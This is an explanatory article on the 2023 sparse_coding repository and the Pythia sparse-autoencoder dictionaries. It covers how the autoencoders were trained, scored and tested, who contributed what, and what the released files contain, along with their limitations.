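# The sparse_coding code and Pythia dictionaries released by Logan Riggs Smith and collaborators

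## Sparse autoencoders and the 2023 replication project

In 2023 Logan Riggs Smith, Hoagy Cunningham, Aidan Ewart, Robert Huben and Lee Sharkey released tools for looking inside language models. The release consisted of a public code repository, sparse_coding, and a collection of trained "dictionaries" for two small open language models, Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M. The repository grew out of code that Cunningham and Riggs Smith first shared on 2 June, and Riggs Smith began uploading the dictionaries to the model-sharing site Hugging Face on 20 July. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023), a paper on the method, followed in September. EleutherAI, the non-profit research group that made the Pythia models, does much of its work in public on the chat platform Discord, where the project also had a thread.

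### Why single neurons are hard to read

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into long lists of numbers called activations. In Pythia-70M, the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to, has 512 numbers per token. The MLP, the feed-forward block inside each layer, has 2,048. A single number sometimes stands for one thing, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated kinds of text. For the residual stream, there is little reason to expect meanings to correspond to individual numbers.

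In 2022, researchers at Anthropic proposed an explanation called superposition. A 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. A network could therefore store more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and allowing some overlap. Suppose two features have a cosine similarity of 0.2 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). When the first is active at strength 5, a reading of the second will include a spurious 1. If the two are rarely active together, the network can discard small readings and lose almost nothing. So the scheme works well only when features are sparse, meaning that each is inactive on most tokens. A single neuron is then one axis along which many features have a component, which is why its behaviour looks jumbled.

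Huben gives a simpler example in his explainer of 16 June 2023, *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*. A model might produce the word "prince" because its activations are 2 times a "royal" feature, plus 0.5 times a "male" feature, plus 3 times a "young" feature. We see only the sum. Recovering the features from many such sums is called sparse dictionary learning, a problem neuroscientists worked on in the 1990s to understand the visual cortex.

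### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that attacks this problem by learning to copy its input through a bottleneck of an unusual kind. The middle layer can be wider than the input, but only a few of its units may be active at a time. In the version that Cunningham and colleagues used, two equations describe it:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Here x is one activation vector from the language model. M is a matrix whose rows are the dictionary, with one row per feature. The number of rows is R times the length of x, so R = 2 gives twice as many features as dimensions. The product Mx measures how far x points along each feature's direction, and b shifts each value up or down. A negative shift works as a threshold, which can screen out spurious values like the 1 in the example above. ReLU then replaces every negative number with zero, and the result,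 c, is the list of feature strengths.

The second equation multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to get x̂, the reconstruction. Using M in both equations ("tied weights") reflects the expectation that the same direction both detects and defines a feature, and it also halves the memory needed for the weights.

Training adjusts M and b to make this quantity small:

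‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the squared distance between the original and the copy. The second is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by α, the sparsity coefficient. Without this penalty, a network with more features than dimensions could rebuild x in countless ways, most of them using a great many features at once. The penalty increases the loss for every active feature. Longer feature vectors would reduce the penalty without reducing the number of active features, because smaller strengths could then produce the same copy. The team prevented this by holding every row of M at length one.

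Riggs Smith published a real decomposition in July 2023, from MLP activations in Pythia-70M. The input was " Let u be f(8). Let w", and the vector to explain was the one at the final token, " w". Out of the whole dictionary two features stood out, and the 2,048 numbers came to roughly

x ≈ 4 × (the letter "w") + 7 × ("Let" followed by a variable name)

The token is a w, and it appears where a mathematical text introduces a variable, which reads like an explanation. The two features add 4α + 7α = 11α to the loss.

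The loss also gives the autoencoder some incentive to combine features that often occur together, as long as it has spare rows. If the two directions were at right angles, a single feature for the exact combination would need a strength of only √(4² + 7²), or about 8, so its penalty would be about 8α, less than that sum. The penalty also pulls strengths below their true values. A commenter on the report that started this line of work illustrated this with the task of guessing the number 2, where the loss is the squared error plus the size of the guess. The best guess is then 1.5. Sharkey had raised the same concern, that sparse autoencoders would systematically underestimate strengths.

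### The report that started it

Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published that report while working at Conjecture, an AI safety company. LessWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, an index of posts on the subject, dates it to 13 December 2022. They presented it as interim work, and its main experiment used synthetic data instead of a language model. They generated random directions, twice as many as there were dimensions, and combined a few at a time into artificial activation vectors. Some directions were more common than others, and some tended to appear together. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on only the combined vectors and checked whether its dictionary matched the original directions.

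The autoencoder recovered the true features, to the researchers' "slight surprise". Success was not guaranteed, because an autoencoder can get a low reconstruction error with entirely the wrong directions. Recovery depended on α falling within a range that spanned almost a factor of ten. Dictionary size mattered less, with anything from one to eight times the true number of features giving almost complete recovery.

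Their yardstick was maximum cosine similarity (MCS). For a feature f and a second set of directions g₁, g₂, …, it is the similarity between f and its nearest neighbour in that set:

MCS(f) = maxₖ (f · gₖ) / (‖f‖ ‖gₖ‖)

Mean max cosine similarity (MMCS) takes each feature in the first set, finds its cosine similarity to its nearest neighbour in the second, and averages the results. It compares nearest neighbours because two dictionaries can hold identical features in a different order.

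The true feature directions in a real language model are unknown, so the report's method was to compare dictionaries with each other, on the reasoning that a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. Two dictionaries of the right size should both find the true features, and so agree. One that is too small has to blend features and will match nothing well. One that is too large will find the true features and leave its surplus rows "dead", meaning they never activate. If each feature in the smaller dictionary is matched to the closest feature in the larger one, dead rows in the larger dictionary have no effect because nothing is matched to them, while dead rows in the smaller one lower the average. Agreement should therefore peak when the smaller dictionary is the right size.

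This is clever, but it assumes that a single correct set of features exists and that separate training runs make different mistakes. A loss that rewards merging features could push every run towards the same wrong answer. Sharkey himself later co-wrote *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (ICLR 2025). *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) raises a wider concern, finding that common quality metrics are broadly similar for trained and random transformers. High MCS is best read as evidence that a feature is reproducible, not that the model uses it.

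The plots from Conjecture's own small language model looked little like the toy ones. On 30 April 2023, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge published a follow-up set of slides, *Minor sparse coding update*, covering work mostly from January and February. This time they used a tiny transformer with a 16-dimensional residual stream, and the results matched the toy data much more closely. They suspected that they had badly undertrained the earlier autoencoders.

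### The two replications

Cunningham and Riggs Smith published their first post, *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, on 2 June 2023. It reproduced the fake-data experiments, which Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai had also replicated. Conjecture's code was proprietary, so the post provided code that others could test and extend. Cunningham and Riggs Smith planned to work next on small transformers, then on automated tests of whether the features made sense, and then on larger models.

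The small-transformer replication followed two weeks later, on 16 June. The researchers found no suitable open model, so they trained one with nanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's compact training code. It had six layers, a residual stream of 32 dimensions, compared with 16 in the original, and MLPs 128 wide. Training took about nine hours on four consumer graphics cards. They then fitted dictionaries of many sizes to the MLP activations of the second layer.

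The main result was that they could recover many more features than the space had dimensions. In a dictionary of 512 features, most had a near-identical match in larger dictionaries, which means more than 256 matched features in a space of 128 dimensions. At 2,048 features the average agreement was lower, but that average combined two separate groups. One had almost perfect matches and was larger than at 512. The other clustered at an MCS of about 0.25 to 0.4, and many of its features never activated.

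Huben ran a simulation and found that this lower cluster sat where random vectors would. A rough calculation supports this. Two random directions in 128 dimensions typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.09, but the best match among 4,096 candidates is near 0.3. An MCS of 0.3 in this setting therefore means no match, and the mean is a poor summary of a dictionary that mixes real features with noise.

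They also explained a puzzling result in the original report. Its heat maps, with dictionary size on one axis and α on the other, showed diagonal bands, and Sharkey and his co-authors had concluded that larger dictionaries need larger penalties and that one must search over both settings together. The bands appeared because the code divided the penalty in the loss by the number of features. Doubling the dictionary halved the penalty on each active feature, so α had to double to compensate, which produces a diagonal on logarithmic axes. Once Cunningham and Riggs Smith removed the division, the bands became vertical and one value of α worked for a broad range of sizes. The loss in the September paper has no such division. In a later comment on the Conjecture report, Sharkey called the division "pretty silly" and credited Logan Smith, from memory ("iirc"), with spotting the problem.

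Longer training improved agreement between dictionaries, but too slowly to show that they would ever fully converge. The learned features were also spread across many neurons. The best-matched features used about 85 of the 128 neurons, slightly more than the 82 for a random vector, as measured by a diversity index that counts how many neurons a feature effectively draws on. There was no sign that each feature was concentrated on a few neurons, as some theories of superposition predict.

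The text that most strongly activated a feature often had a clear theme, such as letters serving as variables in equations. But these were selected examples, and Cunningham and Riggs Smith said they could not conclude anything significant until they had properly compared the features with the neurons and with standard statistical methods. They put the cost at about 20 cents per automated query and had hundreds of features to score for each method, so they asked for a few thousand dollars. OpenAI later granted them model credits. On 17 July, Cunningham published the first such comparison, on Pythia-70M, in *AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*.

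### Who did what

Readers can easily give one person too much credit, partly because the contributors appear under different names. Cunningham writes on LessWrong as Hoagy, and the post list under that name gives the 2023 dates for both replications, the July comparison and the September announcement. Riggs Smith appears as Logan Riggs on the posts and the 2023 paper, as Logan Smith on the conference version, and as Elriggs on Hugging Face.

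The main repository is on Cunningham's GitHub account, HoagyC. The paper links to it, as does SourcePulse's *sparse_coding*, a directory entry that associates the project with Riggs Smith, Ewart and Sharkey. Riggs Smith has a copy on his own account. An early README describes the work as "done with Logan Riggs who wrote the original replication notebook", and includes thanks to Pierre Peigné for the code that generates the fake data. Riggs Smith thanked Cunningham that July for co-developing the original codebase. These accounts suggest that Riggs Smith wrote the first notebook and the two built the early code together.

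The dictionaries are more clearly Riggs Smith's work. The commit log for *autointerp_pythia_70m_layer2_tied_residual* shows that Elriggs uploaded an "initial dictionary" on 20 July 2023, and Riggs Smith's Hugging Face page has more folders for Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M dated 28 September.

Cunningham, Ewart and Riggs Smith divided the work on the paper. The team's announcement of 21 September, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, directed questions about automated interpretation and the MLP results to Cunningham, those about an experiment on tracing one specific behaviour to Ewart, and those about individual features and the circuits connecting them to Riggs Smith. It described four months of effort by three main researchers. The three are marked as equal contributors on the paper, and Sharkey, by then at Apollo Research, says he supervised. The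 conference version, Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), lists the authors in a different order, so the same paper can appear under either Cunningham's name or Huben's.

EleutherAI hosted the conversation, and Cunningham, Ewart and Riggs Smith all listed it as an affiliation. Cunningham also listed the MATS training programme, and Ewart also listed the Bristol AI Safety Centre. The cloud company CoreWeave provided EleutherAI with the computing resources for the project. The Long Term Future Fund funded Riggs Smith, and Huben had a grant from Open Philanthropy.

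## The sparse_coding code: how it trains and tests dictionaries

The sparse_coding repository started in June 2023 as a script for one experiment. By 15 September, when Cunningham and colleagues posted their paper, it held the code for a full set of experiments on Pythia. An early README describes two main files. replicate_toy_models.py reproduces the synthetic-data half of the Conjecture report. run.py, which is more general, runs a real language model such as GPT-2 small on a small sample of the Pile (the public text collection on which EleutherAI trained Pythia) and fits sparse autoencoders to the activations. Cunningham also included helpers for vast.ai, a marketplace for rented GPUs, to speed up sweeps over settings.

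The early repository used a copy of the source code for OpenAI's automatic neuron interpretation tool, saved in the top-level folder, because Cunningham could not get the tool to install. The later version had a dedicated script for automatic interpretation, interpret.py, and could train many autoencoders at once on one or more GPUs, according to SourcePulse. Ewart also released a simplified rewrite, *Easy SAE Training*, under the GitHub name Baidicoot, describing it as "much more readable" than the code the team used for the paper. It splits the work into two scripts, one that saves activations and one that trains on them.

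### From text to a trained dictionary

The pipeline first runs the language model over text from the Pile and saves the activations at one layer. Cunningham and colleagues used 5 to 50 million activation vectors, one per token. For the residual stream of Pythia-70M, 10 million vectors of 512 numbers take up about 10 GB at two bytes per number. One can then train any number of autoencoders on the saved file without running the language model again.

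Training uses Adam, a standard algorithm for adjusting a network's weights, with a learning rate of 0.001. Each run went through the data one to three times, and larger dictionaries took longer to converge. A run finished in under an hour on a single A40, a data-centre graphics card.

Nobody knows the right sparsity coefficient α in advance, so the code trains several autoencoders side by side, each with its own α. In *Easy SAE Training*, the user gives the lowest and highest α as powers of ten, and the program saves each autoencoder labelled with its α. The README's example uses layer 2 of Pythia-70M with R = 8, which gives 4,096 features, and goes through the data twice in batches of 4,096 vectors.

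In these sweeps, raising α smoothly traded reconstruction quality for fewer active features, with no bend in the curve to suggest a natural choice of α. Cunningham and colleagues took this as some evidence that there is no single correct way to break activations into sparse parts, but said that confirming it would take many more experiments. If confirmed, it would undercut the Conjecture report's assumption that there is a single correct set of features.

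So the team had to choose α another way, partly by counting how many features stayed active. They counted a feature as active if it fired more than 10 times across 10 million vectors. In the residual stream, with suitable settings, a dictionary could have at least four times as many features as dimensions before some became inactive. The team settled on α = 0.00086 for the residual stream and 0.00032 for the MLP.

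### Tied weights and the trouble with MLPs

Cunningham and colleagues' third reason for tying the weights was that separate matrices give each feature one direction for reading and another for writing, which makes it unclear which direction is "the feature".

They reported that tying did not hurt performance on residual stream data but sometimes reduced it on MLP data. Except in early layers, the MLP dictionaries had many dead features. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to score, leaving fewer usable features than neurons when the dictionary was meant to provide more. The sparsity penalty cannot be the whole cause, because many features died even at α = 0. The team attributed this to MLP activations leaving much of the space empty, so that a feature can easily get stuck pointing where there is almost no data. Using separate matrices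 kept more features alive.

The team discussed the choice again after Anthropic published its dictionary-learning study, *Towards Monosemanticity*, in October 2023. In a comment on Huben (2023), *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours*, Ewart argued that separate matrices allow a form of noise removal. Suppose two features, a and b, have length one and a cosine similarity of 0.2. A tied encoder measures a along a itself, so it also picks up a fifth of b's strength. A free encoder can measure along (a − 0.2b)/0.96, which gives exactly 1 for a and 0 for b, while the decoder still writes along a. A tied autoencoder has to rely on its threshold to remove that interference.

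Huben replied in favour of tying because it makes experiments easier to interpret. Suppose a feature has a strength of 5 and we subtract 5 times its direction from the activation. Ignoring thresholds, a tied autoencoder will now give that feature a strength of 0, and its reconstruction will lose the vector we subtracted. With separate encoder and decoder directions, the reconstruction loses a different vector from the one we subtracted. Huben also doubted that the available measures of interpretability were fine-grained or reliable enough to settle the question.

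Anthropic's results cannot settle it either, because its setup differed in several ways at once. According to Huben, Anthropic used separate matrices, restarted dead features during training, and trained on 8 billion tokens, compared with about 10 million for the Pythia dictionaries. Anthropic also worked on the MLP of a one-layer model, while the Pythia team worked mainly on the residual stream.

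### Scoring a feature automatically

A dictionary for Pythia-70M with R = 2 has 1,024 features per layer, too many to check by hand across several layers and settings. The team used a method that OpenAI had developed for neurons, in which one language model describes a feature and another tries to predict the feature's behaviour from that description. Cunningham and colleagues ran it as follows:

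1. Take a 64-token fragment from each of the first 50,000 lines of OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, and record the feature's strength on every token, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10. Skip the feature if its strength varies in fewer than 20 fragments.
2. Find the 20 fragments with the highest activation, show five of them to GPT-4 with the strengths marked, and ask for a description of when the feature fires.
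3. Give GPT-3.5 only the description and ask it to predict the strength on every token of ten more fragments, five that strongly activate the feature and five chosen at random from those with some activity.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and real strengths. This is the autointerpretability score.

GPT-3.5 made the predictions because this step needs the probabilities a model assigns to its possible answers, and OpenAI's public API did not provide them for GPT-4.

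In Cunningham's July post, *AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*, GPT-4 described a currency feature as the dollar sign in financial data, and the feature scored 0.38. In one passage, though, it fired at 5.5 on "£", 3.7 on "€" and 4.9 on "$", and at zero on the other 11 tokens. A prediction that marked only the dollar sign would have a correlation of about 0.55 with those values, while one that marked all three symbols equally would have a correlation of 0.98. The feature is easy to understand, and much of the low score comes from a description that is too narrow. A later EleutherAI paper, *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, starts from the problem that this scoring method cannot easily separate the quality of the description from the interpretability of the feature.

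High scores also need careful interpretation, because a feature can score well even if it seems to have several meanings. The September paper lists the first five features of a layer 1 dictionary in their arbitrary order, so they were not hand-picked. The best score was 0.57, for a feature that GPT-4 described as the number "5", with weaker activity on personal names and some nouns. That feature looks polysemantic, yet GPT-3.5 could predict its activity fairly well. The worst score was −0.11, for "actions performed by a subject or object", a description that was slightly worse than useless for predicting the feature's activity.

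### Learned features against the alternatives

A score of 0.4 is hard to interpret without a comparison. Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 features from each of several sources in the residual stream of Pythia-70M. One source was the learned dictionaries, with R = 2 and α = 0.00086, trained this time for ten passes through the data. The others were the default basis (the individual numbers in the residual stream), random directions, and the directions found by two older statistical methods, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the data vary most, while ICA looks for directions whose readings are as statistically independent of each other as possible.

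The learned features had a clear advantage in the early layers, but it shrank with depth. By layer 4 ICA did about as well, and in the last layer the dictionary showed minimal improvement over the alternatives. The dictionaries may be worse there, but the test may also be less suitable. A late feature often matters for its effect on the next word, and the test gave GPT-4 only the text that activated the feature.

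The parity in layer 4 may overstate how well the autoencoder compares with ICA. The team had no version of ICA that ran on GPUs, so they gave it only about 4 million residual stream activations. In a comment on *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models*, one team member said this was 10 to 50 times less data than the autoencoders had, and that ICA might do better with more.

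The comparison could also have been unfair because a learned feature has a threshold and stays inactive on weak readings, whereas a PCA direction is active for half of all possible inputs. Cunningham and colleagues therefore allowed only the K strongest PCA or ICA directions to be active on each token, with K set to the average number of active features in a sparse autoencoder. This accounted for at most a small fraction of the gap. They also rescored everything on random fragments alone, since including the strongest examples makes prediction easier. Scores fell considerably, but the learned features still scored higher, especially in early layers.

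The second check was important because the mixed score had been misleading before. In the July post, learned features from the layer 2 residual stream scored no higher than the default basis on the mixed fragments, but they scored higher on the strongest fragments alone and on the random fragments alone. Cunningham traced this to residual stream dimensions that stay high throughout a passage, such as one full of numbers. GPT-3.5 can use the description "numeric values" to pick out the strong fragments, which is enough for a good correlation across the mixture even if the description doesn't help it predict activations on individual tokens. In September the learned features scored higher on the mixed fragments as well.

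The comparison gives good evidence that, in the early layers of a small model, GPT-4 can describe these directions better than the obvious alternatives. It gives much less support to the superposition hypothesis, because dictionaries with fewer features than dimensions scored about as well as larger ones. Larger dictionaries do give a more accurate reconstruction.

The score also doesn't show that the language model learned the features in training. Pythia models with random weights often score about as well as trained ones, according to *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025), the retitled version of the random-transformer paper mentioned earlier. Heap and colleagues suggest that this is because a random network still passes along information about which token it is processing. Its features tended to respond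 to one or a few particular tokens, which makes them easy to describe. One of the five features in the September list fires on the letter "W" and scored 0.55, and a random network might well have a similar feature. However, the gap between trained and random models was wider for small models such as Pythia-70M, so this objection applies less to the 2023 comparison than to later work on larger models. Heap and colleagues also used a different kind of autoencoder and a cheaper scoring method.

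The random-directions baseline does not rule out the possibility that the directions matter less than the training around them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze parts of the autoencoder at random values, or kept its directions close to random starting points, and trained the rest. On Google's Gemma-2-2B model, these versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal training. "Close" meant a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, so training could still determine up to 36% of a direction's squared length. The 2023 baseline is much easier to beat because it used random directions with no trained encoder, and nobody ran the 2026 test on the Pythia dictionaries in 2023.

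Cost limited the team to 150 features per source. EleutherAI later estimated that interpreting 1.5 million GPT-2 features with earlier methods would cost about $200,000, or 13 cents each, and built a pipeline that could do it for $1,300 using an open model.

### Changing a name inside the model

The indirect-object experiment tests whether changing the features changes what the model does. Given "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", a competent model continues with "Bob". Cunningham and colleagues wanted to make Pythia-410M behave as though the sentence had "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", by editing as few features as possible at layer 11 (of 24, counting from 0).

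The method is called activation patching. They first ran the model on the Vanessa sentence and saved the strength of every feature at every token, along with the model's predictions. They then ran it on the Bob sentence up to layer 11 and replaced each activation vector x with

x′ = x + Σ (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ) fⱼ

where fⱼ is a feature's direction, cⱼ is its strength in the Bob sentence and c̄ⱼ its strength in the Vanessa sentence. The sum covers only the features chosen for patching. If a feature has strength 6 in the Vanessa sentence and 0 in the Bob sentence, the edit adds 6 times its direction. Everything else in x stays as it was, including whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. The model then finishes its run from the edited vectors, and the KL divergence measures how far its predictions still are from those for the Vanessa sentence, with zero meaning identical.

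The team used ACDC, an algorithm for finding which parts of a network matter for a task, to rank the features by their effect on the KL divergence, averaged over 50 examples. They patched the first feature, then the first two, and so on. They ran ACDC separately for PCA, so each method got its own best order.

The sparse dictionaries needed fewer patches than PCA to bring the predictions equally close to the target, and the total edit was smaller. A dictionary trained with α = 0 showed no such advantage, which suggests that the benefit came from sparsity and not just from a different set of directions. Sparse dictionaries are therefore better for finding a few directions that account for most of the effect. Patching every dictionary feature still leaves some divergence, because the dictionary does not capture the whole activation, and a larger α increases that divergence. Patching every PCA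 component reproduces the target activation completely, so PCA is better when the edit must be exact.

This is stronger evidence than a description score because it shows that the features affect the output. But it covers only one simple task, and the team said more work was needed to know whether the result would hold for other tasks. Causal tests can also be easy to pass. In the experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, the partly random autoencoders scored 0.73 on a different editing benchmark, compared with 0.72 for fully trained ones.

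PCA is also a fairly weak baseline, since it finds directions of high variance, which need not isolate names. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, proposed comparing sparse autoencoders with supervised dictionaries, which researchers build using concepts they know are relevant to the task. For the Alice and Bob sentences, a supervised dictionary could consist of directions computed from the known names and their positions. This comparison would show how far a sparse dictionary falls short of a good decomposition, while the 2023 experiment could show only that it outperformed PCA.

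## The released Pythia dictionaries: contents and quality

Riggs Smith's Hugging Face page lists five uploads of trained dictionaries for the two Pythia models between July and November 2023.

### The five uploads

The first file, released on 20 July, was a 15.8 MB file for layer 2 of Pythia-70M's residual stream. Elriggs labelled it "autointerp", which suggests that it belongs with Cunningham's study *AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives*. That study, published three days earlier, scored features from the same layer. A larger layer 2 file followed on 4 September, in the folder *pythia-70m-deduped-layer-2*.

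The two main sets date from 28 September, a week after the team announced its paper. *pythia-70m-deduped* covers all six layers of the smaller model at R = 6, which gives 3,072 features per dictionary. *pythia-410m-deduped* covers 13 of the larger model's 24 layers (the even-numbered ones from 0 to 22 and the final layer, 23) at R = 4, which gives 4,096 features. Both sets are for the residual stream and use tied weights. The fifth upload, on 8 November, was another Pythia-70M folder, *pythia-70M-deduped-sae*.

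"Deduped" refers to the language model. EleutherAI trained each size of Pythia twice, once on the Pile and once on the Pile with duplicate documents removed. According to EleutherAI's model card, *pythia 70m*, the two versions of a given size have the same hyperparameters. A dictionary for one therefore has the right shape for the other, so using it on the wrong model will produce poor results but no error message.

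Riggs Smith saved the dictionaries at several stages of training. Layer 1 of Pythia-70M has seven subfolders, numbered 0, 1, 3, 7, 15, 31 and 63. If the count starts at zero, these are snapshots after 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 units of training. Layer 4 of Pythia-410M has five subfolders, which, counting the same way, run from 8 units to 80.

These dictionaries are larger, relative to the model, than the R = 2 dictionaries used in the paper's main interpretability comparison. Cunningham and colleagues found that dictionary size made little difference to the scores, so the published scores are a reasonable guide to the released features, although they were measured on different features. The team could reliably keep every feature active only up to R = 4, so some rows in the Pythia-70M set, which uses R = 6, may be dead.

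### Nine dictionaries to a file

Each file in the main Pythia-410M set has the name learned_dicts.pt, in the plural, and takes up 151 MB. That is far more than one dictionary needs:

4,096 × 1,024 weights + 4,096 thresholds = 4,198,400 numbers

4,198,400 × 4 bytes ≈ 16.8 MB

The files use PyTorch's standard four-byte number format, so the last step is reliable. Nine such dictionaries take up 151 MB. The 56.7 MB layer 2 file for Pythia-70M would also be consistent with nine dictionaries, each taking up 6.3 MB with R = 6. But that folder's name doesn't give R, and 27 dictionaries with R = 2 would take up the same space.

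The nine dictionaries in each file probably correspond to the nine values of α in one training sweep, since it would be natural to save these together. If so, the Pythia-410M folder holds 117 training runs (13 layers times nine values of α), each saved at five stages. One file per layer at each stage makes 65 files, and 65 × 151 MB matches the folder's total of 9.82 GB.

So a user has to choose among the nine, and neither main folder has a README. Samuel Marks and Aaron Mueller's later Pythia-70M release, *Some open-source dictionaries and dictionary learning infrastructure*, came with tables of reconstruction error. Riggs Smith and Ewart give some general guidance in *Sparse Autoencoders: Future Work*, a list of research ideas from September 2023. They had seen evidence, from manual inspection and automated scoring, that sparser dictionaries have cleaner features. This favours a high α for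 interpreting features and a low one for accurate reconstruction. They left open whether 20 active features per token is better than 60.

### Loading the files

The files are Python pickles, which store an object together with the names of the classes needed to rebuild it. These files refer to autoencoders.learned_dict.TiedSAE, a class from the sparse_coding repository, so loading a dictionary requires a copy of the repository where Python can find it. The July file instead refers to a class called AutoEncoder in the running script, so the user has to define that class first.

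Loading a pickle can also run arbitrary code, so Hugging Face scans pickle files. It marked all 65 dictionary files in the Pythia-410M folder as suspicious. The scan of one file lists four imports, three of which are standard parts of Python or PyTorch. The fourth is the TiedSAE class, which probably caused the warning because it is unfamiliar to the scanner. Nothing in the list suggests malicious code.

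The main sets went up without a launch post. A reader commenting on *Sparse Autoencoders: Future Work* asked whether the team planned to release any trained autoencoders. Someone replied that they did, for both Pythia models and probably GPT-2 small. A commenter who was almost certainly Riggs Smith later wrote "I actually do have some publicly hosted" and linked to the two main sets, a notebook for downloading and interpreting them, and some simple training code. Anthropic's dictionary-learning paper comes up in the discussion, so the links were posted in October at the earliest. The commenter wanted to add visualisations and Anthropic's training tricks before writing a public post.

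### Feature 52, a dollar sign

In July 2023, Riggs Smith did his most detailed study of a single feature, using an earlier dictionary for the layer 2 MLP of Pythia-70M. Feature 52 appeared to detect the dollar sign that opens a LaTeX formula. He ran 500,000 tokens through the model and looked at where the feature activated most strongly. In one passage, its activation was 3.5 on the first opening dollar sign and 5 on the second, and it did not activate on the closing ones.

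A feature can look consistent in its strongest examples but respond to something else at lower activations, so he also sampled examples from each band of activation. They were still mostly LaTeX, but one of the weakest, with an activation of 0.14, was the dollar sign in "$ 100 billion tariff". To test whether the feature was partly about money, he put each token in the model's vocabulary in front of the text " for all $". Only 97 tokens were in the group that lowered the activation most, and they tended to concern money. In other hand-written examples, adding "sold" cut the activation sharply and combining mathematical words raised it. The feature's response to a dollar sign therefore depended on whether the context was mathematical or financial.

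He also checked that the feature did not simply duplicate a single neuron. On all ten of its strongest examples, the same 60 neurons were above their own 80th percentile. Other cut-offs gave between three and several hundred neurons, so the exact number means little. By comparison, most features in a dictionary that had merely copied the neurons tracked just one neuron.

The feature's effect on the model's output was harder to interpret. When Riggs Smith subtracted the feature from the activations, only LaTeX-related tokens were affected, but some became more likely and others less. He also tried the "logit lens", which treats a direction as if it were the model's final output and lists the tokens it would promote. This produced no meaningful results for feature 52 or for the ten features with the highest MCS. The study's evidence about what activates this feature is good, but it shows much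 less about how the model uses it.

### Where "600+ features" came from

Riggs Smith reported that the dictionary had learned more than 600 features. He based this count on the features' MCS with a separately trained dictionary. Feature 52, for example, had an MCS of about 0.99. He looked through the 70 best-matched features for roughly two minutes each, so for most of the 600, the only evidence was that the two dictionaries agreed. The count was also well below the layer's 2,048 neurons, so it was not enough to establish that the model stores more features than neurons. He expected that 8,000 to 16,000 features could be learned.

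Most of the low-MCS features were dead, with fewer than ten activations and usually none. Those that did activate looked more polysemantic as MCS fell, with exceptions such as feature 1580, which affected only the prediction of what comes after "rom", such as "berg" or "eters".

He later added a correction saying that, after training other dictionaries on more data, he had found more low-MCS features that seemed meaningful, so one dictionary could learn features that another missed. He planned to work out what percentage of low-MCS features were meaningful. Without that percentage, 600 is best read as a rough count of the features two dictionaries shared, and is a poor estimate of how many the dictionary had learned.

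### Stronger results in the residual stream

In his next post, *Really Strong Features Found in Residual Stream*, he turned to residual stream activations, the kind the released dictionaries cover. He reported more than 3,000 features, again judged by MCS, in the layer 2 residual stream, which has only 512 dimensions. His examples came from a dictionary of about 2,000 features, so the count presumably came from the largest one he trained, at eight times the width of the residual stream.

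Most of the features responded to single words or close variants, such as "not" and "'t". Others depended on context. One responded to the question-and-answer format of Stack Exchange pages, and deleting the opening "Q" greatly weakened it. A last-name feature lost about half its strength without the first name. Removing a title-case feature lowered the log-probability of " Of" by 4 in one example, which makes the word about 55 times less likely if the logarithm is natural. The MLP features had not shown such a clear effect on output. Riggs Smith said he had written the post quickly and still needed to compare the results with baselines.

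A feature can have a high MCS because its direction is large or common, whether or not it has an interesting meaning. The feature with the highest MCS across many layers and model sizes seemed to mark the beginning and end of the first sentence. Riggs Smith thought it lined up with "outlier dimensions", a few unusually large numbers in the residual stream that any autoencoder has to capture to get a low reconstruction error. A commenter made a similar point about common words, and Riggs Smith agreed that the method would favour frequent features and those most important for reconstruction.

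Cunningham and colleagues took the same approach further in the September paper. They found a feature that activates almost only on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowers the model's prediction of "s", as in "let's". Other features cover the apostrophes in words like "I'll" and "don't". They also traced a closing-parenthesis feature in layer 5 back through the model. They took 20 texts that activated it strongly and removed each layer 4 feature in turn to see which ones it depended on. The closing-parenthesis feature is number 2027 in its dictionary, so R must have been close to 4 or higher, nearer to the released sets than to the R = 2 dictionaries in the scoring experiment. The team searched for these features, so a typical one may be worse.

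### What the reconstruction leaves out

Readable features are of limited use if the dictionary misses much of what the model computes. To measure this, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the layer 2 residual stream of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the remaining layers on it. Perplexity on the Pile rose from 25 to 40. The model's next-token predictions therefore became much less certain, roughly equivalent to a choice among 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25. This corresponds to an increase in the usual training loss of ln(40/25), or about 0.47 per token.

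That is a large loss from replacing one layer, and it limits what anyone can conclude from these dictionaries. If an analysis of the features finds no trace of some behaviour, the behaviour may depend on the part of the activations that the reconstruction dropped. The team did not say which R or α gave the figure, so it is only a rough guide to any particular released dictionary. Riggs Smith and Ewart reported a partial remedy outside the paper. They trained the autoencoder to preserve the model's predictions as well as the activations, which made the increase in perplexity smaller at a similar sparsity but the reconstruction somewhat worse.

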